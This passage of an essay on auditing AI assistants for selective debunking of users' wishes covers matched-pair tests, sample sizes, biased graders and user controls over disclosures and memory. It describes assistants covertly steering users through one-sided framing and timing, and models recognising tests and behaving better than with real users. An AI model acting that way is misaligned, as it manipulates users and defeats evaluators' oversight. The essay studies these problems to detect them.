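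The auditor would then vary the request, with some users asking why they want the thing, some asking for help deciding, and some asking only for help planning. The planning requests are especially useful because anything the assistant says there about the want's origins is unprompted. The test also needs some pairs that the assistant should treat differently, like Rosa and Ines. A model that treated those two alike would be missing an important difference, even if it treated the other pairs evenly.

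A model that nudged some users toward the city and others toward home could show an average gap of zero because the opposite leanings cancel out, so the auditor should predict the direction of each gap beforehand. The auditor could ask the model many times, in separate conversations, which of the two lives it would choose for the user, much as Pradhan and colleagues did with opinions, and then predict that it debunks the wish for the other life. The auditor would also predict that the assistant spares wishes that make money for the developer or operator.

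Graders would score four things about each reply. The table shows how a lean toward the city might appear in the guilt pair:

| What the graders record | Replies about the orchard | Replies about the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant volunteers an origin | It mentions guilt in 30% of replies | It mentions guilt in 15% of replies |
| Tone | "This may just be guilt" | "You're loyal to the people who helped you" |
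| Evidence | One remark is enough for a diagnosis | "It's hard to know from what you've told me" |
| Kind of explanation | She wants it because of how she grew up | She wants it because she likes running a team |

The last row draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle's distinction between two ways of explaining what people do on purpose. A reason explanation gives the considerations the person had in mind, such as that running a team is satisfying. A causal history explanation gives the background that led the person to have those reasons, such as an upbringing, which they may never have thought about. Malle and his colleagues found that people give relatively more reasons for their own actions and relatively more background for other people's.

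Malle's theory is about actions, but it extends easily to desires if a person's reasons for wanting something are whatever they see in it. Both explanations in the last row could be true, and neither is harshly worded. But one describes Maya as someone who has found work worth doing, while the other describes her as someone still being influenced by her childhood.

Explaining something by its background causes can protect it from blame as well as discredit it. When Phan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it attributed various harms to the religion's own teachings and institutions. When they asked it to criticize Islam, it refused to make a blanket attack and attributed harms to governments, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations, which shielded the religion itself. Graders should therefore record the kind of explanation separately from whether it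 makes the desire look better or worse.

### How many replies would it take?

The number of replies an auditor needs depends mostly on the size of the gap. Suppose the true rates at which a model volunteers an origin are *a* for one desire and *b* for the other, with an average of *m*. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs this many independent replies on each side:

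*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.8416 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

For 30% against 15%, the top of the fraction is about 2.711 and the bottom is 0.0225, which gives 121 replies per side after rounding up. For 20% against 17%, the top is about 2.366 and the bottom is 0.0009, which gives 2,629. The auditor therefore needs about 22 times as many replies to detect a gap one fifth as large.

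Small gaps can still matter. If a million people asked about each of two desires, a gap of three percentage points would mean that 30,000 more people heard a discrediting story about one desire than about the other. An audit with 121 replies per side would detect that gap only about 9% of the time. A developer that ran this audit could truthfully report "no significant bias" even though the audit had little chance of finding the gap.

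The replies also have to be independent. Suppose an auditor writes 12 pairs and samples each side ten times, for 120 replies per side. If the model produces nearly the same reply to a prompt every time, those replies are closer to 12 observations. Writing more pairs helps more than resampling the same ones.

Testing four measures also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the measures are independent, a perfectly even-handed model has about a 19% chance of failing at least one. The auditor should name the main measure in advance or set a stricter threshold for each.

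### What existing evaluations already measure

Many of the tools for testing even-handedness exist, but developers and researchers built them for politics. Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. It scored whether a model engaged equally well with both sides, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. On the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

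OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. An AI grader scores each reply for five kinds of bias. One is asymmetric coverage, which means emphasizing one perspective when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. The grader could catch a reply that dwelt on Maya's guilt and left out the rivalry after she had asked about both wishes. But it looks at one reply at a time, so it would miss an assistant that debunked one user's wish for the orchard and left another user's wish for the promotion unquestioned.

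In a comparison by Phan and colleagues, models' scores for even-handedness depended heavily on the measure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 90% on Anthropic's test of whether a model helps both sides equally. On the researchers' own measure of whether the tone and framing match, which uses an AI judge and 1,000 paired requests, the same models scored 38% and 39%. The two scales aren't equivalent, but the contrast suggests that a model can help both sides readily and still describe them very differently. Selective debunking is largely a matter of framing, so a high score for equal help would be weak evidence that a model avoids it.

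They also tested a simple remedy, putting Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness before every request to Claude Opus 4.7. Consistency of framing rose from 39% to 51%, but helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%, so the average barely changed. Training a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts with rewards for both qualities worked better, raising its framing score from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%.

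Phan and colleagues expect the method to work for any covert manipulation that researchers can reliably provoke, which might include selective debunking. The training rewards replies that fall between a left-leaning sample and a right-leaning one, both written by an AI. If one sample is more biased than the other, the model learns a skewed idea of the middle. The same problem would arise with selective debunking, because someone would have to supply one reply biased toward the orchard for Maya and another equally biased toward the city.

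Other audits check models against their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models this way. With each company's own models judging compliance with its rules, Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. OpenAI's later suite, by Guo and Wolfe, found compliance between 72% and 89% across six of the company's models.

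Such audits test many rules with few prompts each. Ahmed and colleagues used 20 prompts per rule, and Guo and Wolfe used 596 prompts for 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three each. At the rates above, it takes 121 replies about each desire to detect a model that volunteers origins twice as often for one desire as for another, so neither audit could detect it. Guo and Wolfe describe their suite as low-resolution and plan to add more prompts.

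### Graders with opinions

All of these evaluations use AI models to score at least some replies, and a grader can share the bias it is meant to detect. A grader biased in favor of ambition may rate a remark about guilt as perceptive and an equivalent remark about rivalry as unkind.

Agreement between graders doesn't rule this out. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of its even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. But models trained on much the same text could agree because they share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports a disagreement in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

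Graders can also follow a rule too literally. Under one of OpenAI's rules, the assistant should admit that it lacks training and give only generic advice when someone is in immediate danger. Ahmed and colleagues found that AI judges applying this rule marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. A judge applying a rule against "unsolicited psychological claims" might similarly penalize an assistant for warning Rosa.

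The scoring method can change where the bias seems to lie. Han scored one model's replies by three methods. An older method showed the largest differences when the prompts named the groups, while a newer one showed larger differences when the names were removed. A second reader checked 20 cases by hand and broadly supported the original reading in only eight.

An auditor could also apply the invariance condition to the grader. The auditor would take a reply that questions the desire for the orchard, rewrite it to question the desire for the promotion in the same words, and have the grader score both. If the scores differ, the grader is biased, and the auditor can replace it or correct for the bias. Human graders should go through the same check.

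### Time, personalization and models that guess they are being tested

Most of these evaluations cover single replies or short conversations, but an assistant can also steer someone by when it raises things. Suppose it mentions the guilt and the rivalry once each, in the same tone and on equally good evidence, but raises the guilt in the week Maya has to answer her employer and the rivalry two months after she has accepted. Each reply would pass if evaluated separately. To catch this, an auditor would need simulated users whose conversations run over many sessions and include a deadline.

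An auditor who tests an assistant with only one invented user also learns little about how it treats others. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), six models answered survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less.

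An assistant might question a secular graduate's wish to go home but not a churchgoer's. Language may matter too. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reuses Anthropic's scoring method and reports that models' political neutrality changes with the language of the prompt. For refusals and hedging, it subtracts one side's score from the other's, so the sign of the result shows which side was treated worse. An audit of how assistants treat desires should also keep the sign.

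A model may also detect that it is being tested. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind an ordinary survey question, 94% of 353 answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling the models that the asker was an academic auditor barely changed their political answers, as one would expect if they had already assumed it. Matched pairs about desires would also show signs of being a test, such as tidy notes, two evenly balanced lives and a question that invites a psychological remark. A model that recognized these signs might be more careful than it is with real users.

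Testing on real conversations avoids some of these problems. OpenAI ran its political test on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed any sign of bias. The figure is low partly because people seldom ask slanted political questions, so a similar figure for how a model explains the origins of desires should count only conversations in which someone discusses a wish. Real conversations don't come in matched pairs, but a developer could create a pair by removing identifying details from one, replacing the wish for an orchard with a wish for a promotion, and sending both versions to the model. Outside auditors would need the developer's cooperation to do this, and auditors and developers alike would need consent from the users who had shared their wishes.

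## What would user control over origin disclosures require?

An assistant could pass every audit described above and still tell Maya more about her guilt than she wanted to hear. Auditors can check whether a company treats different wishes fairly, but Maya is the obvious person to decide whether the assistant should examine her wishes at all. An on-off switch wouldn't give her much control, because the assistant could still use any choices the switch left to it to steer her.

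### Only when asked, or unprompted

If an assistant discusses where a desire came from only when a user asks, someone planning a move won't have to hear a theory about their childhood. But the rule wouldn't have helped Maya, because she asked what she really wanted. It would also leave Rosa without a warning that her online partner's messages match a fraudster's script, since fraud victims rarely know what to ask.

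If the assistant first asks permission ("Would you like to hear where your wish to go home might come from?"), the question gives away part of the answer. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, describe the same problem in medicine, using John Stuart Mill's example of a traveler about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If you ask him whether he wants to know if the bridge is safe, he will guess that it isn't, because, as they put it, "the asking does the telling." A doctor who offers to discuss one particular disease likewise reveals that she has it in mind.

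Davies and Savulescu point out that when doctors offer screening for Down's syndrome in every pregnancy, parents learn nothing from the offer itself. An assistant could likewise make an offer whenever someone faces a large decision: "I can go through where each of these wishes might have come from, if that would help." Maya could say no without learning that the assistant had noticed her guilt. The assistant has to make the offer even when it has nothing to disclose, because otherwise she would soon learn that an offer meant it had noticed something.

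### Which desires, and which facts

Users could also put some subjects off limits. Maya might welcome questions about her career but not about her family. But the orchard involves both, so an assistant that obeyed her might question only the promotion.

Limits on personal data can have the same effect. Suppose she tells the assistant not to use anything she has said about her father's health. The request is reasonable, but it removes much of the evidence for guilt and none of the evidence for rivalry. The assistant should at least tell her that the limit affects one option more than the other.

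To set such limits, she needs to know what the assistant has stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about a sample of its users. About half contained psychological information, and 73% of those recorded a desire, broadly defined to include preferences and goals. One memory recorded that a user fears failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions." Only 4% of the memories followed a detectable request to remember something. Most memories were faithful to what users had said, but a few were guesses. When someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. An assistant could make a similar guess from Maya's note congratulating her classmate and record that she sees the classmate as a rival.

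Zaman and Hoque (2026) found much the same in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a study of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT created over 95% of these users' memory entries without an explicit request. They also report that it recorded temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. If it treated feelings the same way, it could record Maya's guilt from one bad evening as a permanent part of her profile.

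Users have since gained more control. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new system for combining what ChatGPT learns across conversations. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can read, add to, and update a summary of what ChatGPT has gathered, and tell it when to refer to that information. Control over when ChatGPT uses a fact matters as much as control over what it stores. Maya may want ChatGPT to consider her father's bad back when she plans a visit, but not when she asks about her motives.

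### Consent once, or every time

Maya could consent once, when she sets up the assistant. This is simple and doesn't reveal anything the assistant has noticed about her. But if she agrees in January to "honest feedback about my goals", she can't foresee what the assistant will tell her in June.

Asking users before each disclosure would suit the occasion better, but people tire of interruptions. Smith and colleagues tested a prototype on 12 people before their main experiment on exposing manipulation. The participants rarely used a panel that stayed beside the conversation, and most wanted to continue without repeated warnings. The final version therefore interrupted people once and let them open further explanations.

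Some users would also be asked for consent while they were upset. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support to rate privacy controls in imagined situations. Participants thought an extra identity check protected them about as well as being able to delete conversations, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot. One said that even logging in can take more energy when you are depressed.

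A permission that expires after a few months would avoid some of these problems, especially if the assistant asked Maya to renew it when no decision was pending. She could also ask to hear about origins early or not at all, so she never has to decide while a passing doubt is fresh.

### Rival stories, evidence and the rule

When the assistant does discuss origins, it could show Maya how it chose what to say. It might write, "I looked for one reason to doubt each wish and one reason to trust it, using your messages since March." It would then list the guilt, the grafting, the rivalry and the year as a manager, each with a link to what she had written. Stating what it had left out might also reduce selection neglect, as the reminder did in Enke's experiment.

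According to Engadget, ChatGPT users can already see which information it used to personalize an answer. But such a list would show Maya that the assistant had used her remarks about guilt, without showing that it had left out her classmate. The assistant may also be unable to identify what it missed. OpenAI's Model Spec notes that ChatGPT may drop part of a very long conversation and that the user may not know which parts the model can still access.

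The stated rule could also be wrong. Training might bias which facts a model selects even when its answer describes them as the most relevant, and nothing in the answer would reveal the bias. The company could write software that withholds the reply until the model has filled in all four stories, so the rule wouldn't depend on the model's description of itself. The model would still decide what to put in each story and how vividly to describe it.

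### A record for later

Maya can't see a pattern in a single reply. If the assistant kept a record, she might find after six months that it had questioned her wish to go home nine times and her wish for the promotion once. Her brother or a therapist could also check the record, and would be more likely than she is to notice what was missing. A second AI might help, unless it had the same bias.

The record would also list her least flattering motives. Participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues worried about a "snoopy spouse" or relatives reading their conversations, and one wanted to avoid a "cringe archive" of past feelings. Each time she reread the list, it could weaken a wish again.

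A safer record might contain only the dates, the wish the assistant questioned, and whether it also gave a reason to trust that wish. Maya should be able to delete the record, but the operator shouldn't, because a company that had steered her could otherwise remove the evidence.

### Two settings for Maya

Suppose the assistant offers two settings, "only when I ask" and "question all my major goals equally." They would work out as follows.

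| What happens | "Only when I ask" | "Question all my major goals equally" |
|---|---|---|
| Maya wants help planning her first months as a manager | The assistant helps and leaves her motives alone | It may bring up the rivalry, but must then bring up the guilt too |
| She asks why she misses the orchard | It can answer about the orchard alone | It also examines her wish for the promotion |
| She asks what she really wants | It can mention the guilt and leave out the rivalry | It has to examine both wishes |
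| She writes late at night, upset about her father | It doesn't bring up origins | It may question her wish to go home at a bad moment |
| She starts talking to the assistant every evening | It doesn't ask why | It doesn't ask why, unless this counts as a major goal |

The setting "only when I ask" prevents unprompted debunking but still permits the reply that sent Maya toward the city in the original example. "Question all my major goals equally" rules out that reply, but it could leave her doubting everything she wants. "Equally" also needs a definition, and the invariance condition would work better than asking the same number of questions about every goal.

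A combination would suit her better: "Don't bring up origins unless I ask, but when I ask about a choice, cover every option, including staying where I am." That would have prevented both one-sided replies, but it still wouldn't make the assistant ask why she talks to it every evening.

### When users choose the targets

Maya might use her control to debunk selectively. If homesickness embarrasses her, she could tell the assistant, "Whenever I talk about going home, remind me that it's only guilt." People make similar requests to help them quit smoking, and she knows that the reminders are one-sided. But her embarrassment also has an origin, perhaps her colleagues' teasing about the orchard. In that case, the assistant would reinforce the effect of their teasing every evening.

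The AI should still usually do as she asks, since it is her wish. It could point out once that she has asked for only one side, and let the instruction lapse after a month unless she renews it. It also shouldn't claim to know that the wish is "only" guilt.

A vague request raises the opposite problem. If Maya says "help me grow" or "challenge me," the assistant has to decide which wishes to challenge. A model that favored growth, like those Chen and colleagues tested, might start with the orchard. The assistant could ask her to choose from a list of goals, but a list containing only the orchard would suggest that something was wrong with that goal. The list should therefore include every major goal she has mentioned, in an order that doesn't depend on the assistant's opinion of them.

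### May someone refuse the truth about herself?

"Only when I ask" would let Maya remain ignorant of something true about herself. Medical ethicists have long debated whether patients may do this. Davies and Savulescu discuss the bioethicist Andorno's example of Peter, who takes part in a study but declines to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease. Andorno defends a right not to know, and he and others argue that a person can autonomously choose to remain ignorant.

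Critics think it is incoherent to defend ignorance in the name of autonomy. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argue that people can't govern their own lives without information that bears on their choices. Rosamond Rhodes says that someone who chooses ignorance leaves what happens to chance.

Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, answers the critics about genetic information. A man who refuses a test for Huntington's disease may make plans he can't complete, but they can still reflect his own values. She doesn't think the same is true of every kind of ignorance about oneself. In one of her examples, Gina plans to become a mother because people around her expect it. If she examined herself more closely, she would find she had no strong desire to raise children. Bortolotti thinks that Gina's ignorance of her own mind, and of the pressure on it, undermines her claim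 to be the author of her plan.

This seems to count against letting Maya refuse, since an origin story is about this kind of influence. But Gina is mistaken about whether she wants children, while Maya really does want the orchard. Bortolotti also considers a version in which the pressure has made Gina really want children. The problem there is partly that this wish fits badly with her other aspirations, and Maya could look for a similar conflict without hearing a theory about her guilt. An origin story is also less reliable than a genetic test, so Maya may be declining only a chatbot's guess.

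Davies and Savulescu propose a compromise that separates decisions about whether to receive information from the later decisions that would use it. A person can make a well-informed choice to stay uninformed, even though some of her later choices will be less autonomous as a result. But she has to know roughly what she is refusing. The setting's description could read, "I may notice possible causes of your wishes, including unflattering ones. If you turn this off, I won't bring them up." The right they describe also binds only particular people in an institution, such as a patient's doctors. By analogy, Maya's refusal would bind the assistant, but her brother could still say what he thinks.

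Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, argues that a wish not to know is one consideration among several rather than a right. In Maya's case the difference hardly matters, because nobody else has much to lose if she never hears about her guilt.

Rosa has more at stake. Mill thought it permissible to stop the traveler long enough to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Rosa presumably doesn't want to send her savings to a fraudster, so even the "only when I ask" setting should let the assistant warn her, and the assistant should tell her about this exception when she chooses the setting. The assistant can tell her that the messages match a known script without speculating about whether she is lonely.

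### Preferences about changing one's preferences

Maya may care how her wishes change as well as what they become. Franklin and colleagues call such concerns preference-change preferences. She might be glad to lose interest in the orchard after spending a winter there, but not because of something a chatbot said. If she recorded that preference beforehand, she could later judge whether the assistant had respected it.

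This would also help with Byrnes's problem that a changed person may approve of the change, because Maya would have recorded her preference before the assistant's advice could affect it. Franklin and colleagues argue that how a preference forms matters even when the person would endorse the result. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal influence because it prevents people from correctly understanding why they have a preference. One-sided debunking can leave Maya with a similar mistake even though it isn't subliminal, because she would think she had examined both wishes and found one less convincing.

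Preferences about change have origins too. Maya may distrust advice about her feelings because her father always did, or want the assistant to challenge her because her office admires toughness. An assistant could use such origins to argue against the setting she chose, for example by saying, "You only turned this off because you're afraid of what I'd say." If such a remark were enough to change her mind, the control would not protect her from the assistant's influence.

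But Maya's setting can have authority even if her reasons for choosing it were flawed. A patient may refuse an operation partly out of stubbornness, and the surgeon still must not operate. The assistant should follow the setting without questioning her reasons for choosing it, unless she asks it to. She should also be able to change it, preferably on a separate page where the assistant can't argue with her.

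But earlier choices shouldn't always take precedence over later ones. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. The assistant should stop challenging Maya if she begs it to, even if she once ticked a box marked "challenge me".

### Most people keep the default

All these controls matter little to people who never open the settings. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a system that could choose a slower "reasoning" model for the user. Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the share of users who used such models each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison took this to show how few people had used the old menu to switch models.

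Many chatbot users don't know what privacy controls they have. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least weekly. In mid-2024, 76.5% were unsure whether they could stop companies from training models on their data, and only 14% knew that they could. In a small study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), none of the ten participants looked for the built-in privacy controls while using an ordinary chatbot. When a panel showed them two of these controls, five used at least one.

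People use some controls. Of the participants Kwesi and colleagues asked about deleting conversations, 46% had done it, compared with 14% of those asked about opting out of training. Many found it hard to understand how training worked, whereas deletion is easy to picture. A setting labeled "Let the assistant discuss the origins of my desires" would probably confuse people too, and "Don't guess at my motives unless I ask" is clearer.

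The default should probably be the combined setting described above, with an exception for fraud and danger. Doctors have a general duty to inform their patients, so they can reasonably assume that a patient wants to know. An assistant has no comparable duty to explain people's wishes to them, so it shouldn't treat silence as consent.

### When someone else holds the controls

In OpenAI's Model Spec, an operator's instructions outrank a user's, and the user may never see them. Maya could choose "only when I ask" and still find that the recruitment service's assistant questioned her wish to go home. To prevent this, her setting would have to outrank the operator's instructions. An operator could still turn off all discussion of where desires come from, since a bank's assistant has no need to discuss anyone's childhood. But the operator shouldn't be able to choose which desires the assistant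 questions.

The same limit makes sense for employers, who have an interest in Maya's wish to leave. DuckDuckGo, which has a commercial interest in privacy, notes in its *Survey* (2026) that employers can access work accounts for AI services. Maya's manager could therefore learn that she was thinking of quitting from a record meant to protect her. Work assistants should keep no such record by default.

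Parents have a better claim to some control, because they are responsible for their children's safety. But suppose a fifteen-year-old wants to leave her family's church, and her parents tell the assistant to question that wish but never the wish to stay. They are entitled to argue with her themselves, but if the assistant presented their view as its own observation, she wouldn't know the argument was theirs. Parents could reasonably turn origin disclosures off, but they shouldn't be able to choose which of their child's desires the assistant questions.

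Children also need protection from the assistant's own guesses. They have less experience to help them judge a story about why they want something, and many good interests begin with copying someone. Telling a nine-year-old that she draws only because her sister does might be accurate, but it might also end her interest before she finds out whether she likes drawing. With young children, the assistant shouldn't volunteer discrediting stories about harmless wishes or keep a lasting record of their motives. If a child asks why she likes something, it can offer several possibilities and suggest that she keep trying it. But no setting should block warnings about adults who may be trying to exploit her.

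OpenAI's rules can already vary with a user's age, so a company could give teenagers more control as they grow older. A sixteen-year-old might choose when the assistant discusses her motives and keep the answers private from her parents, unless she was in danger.
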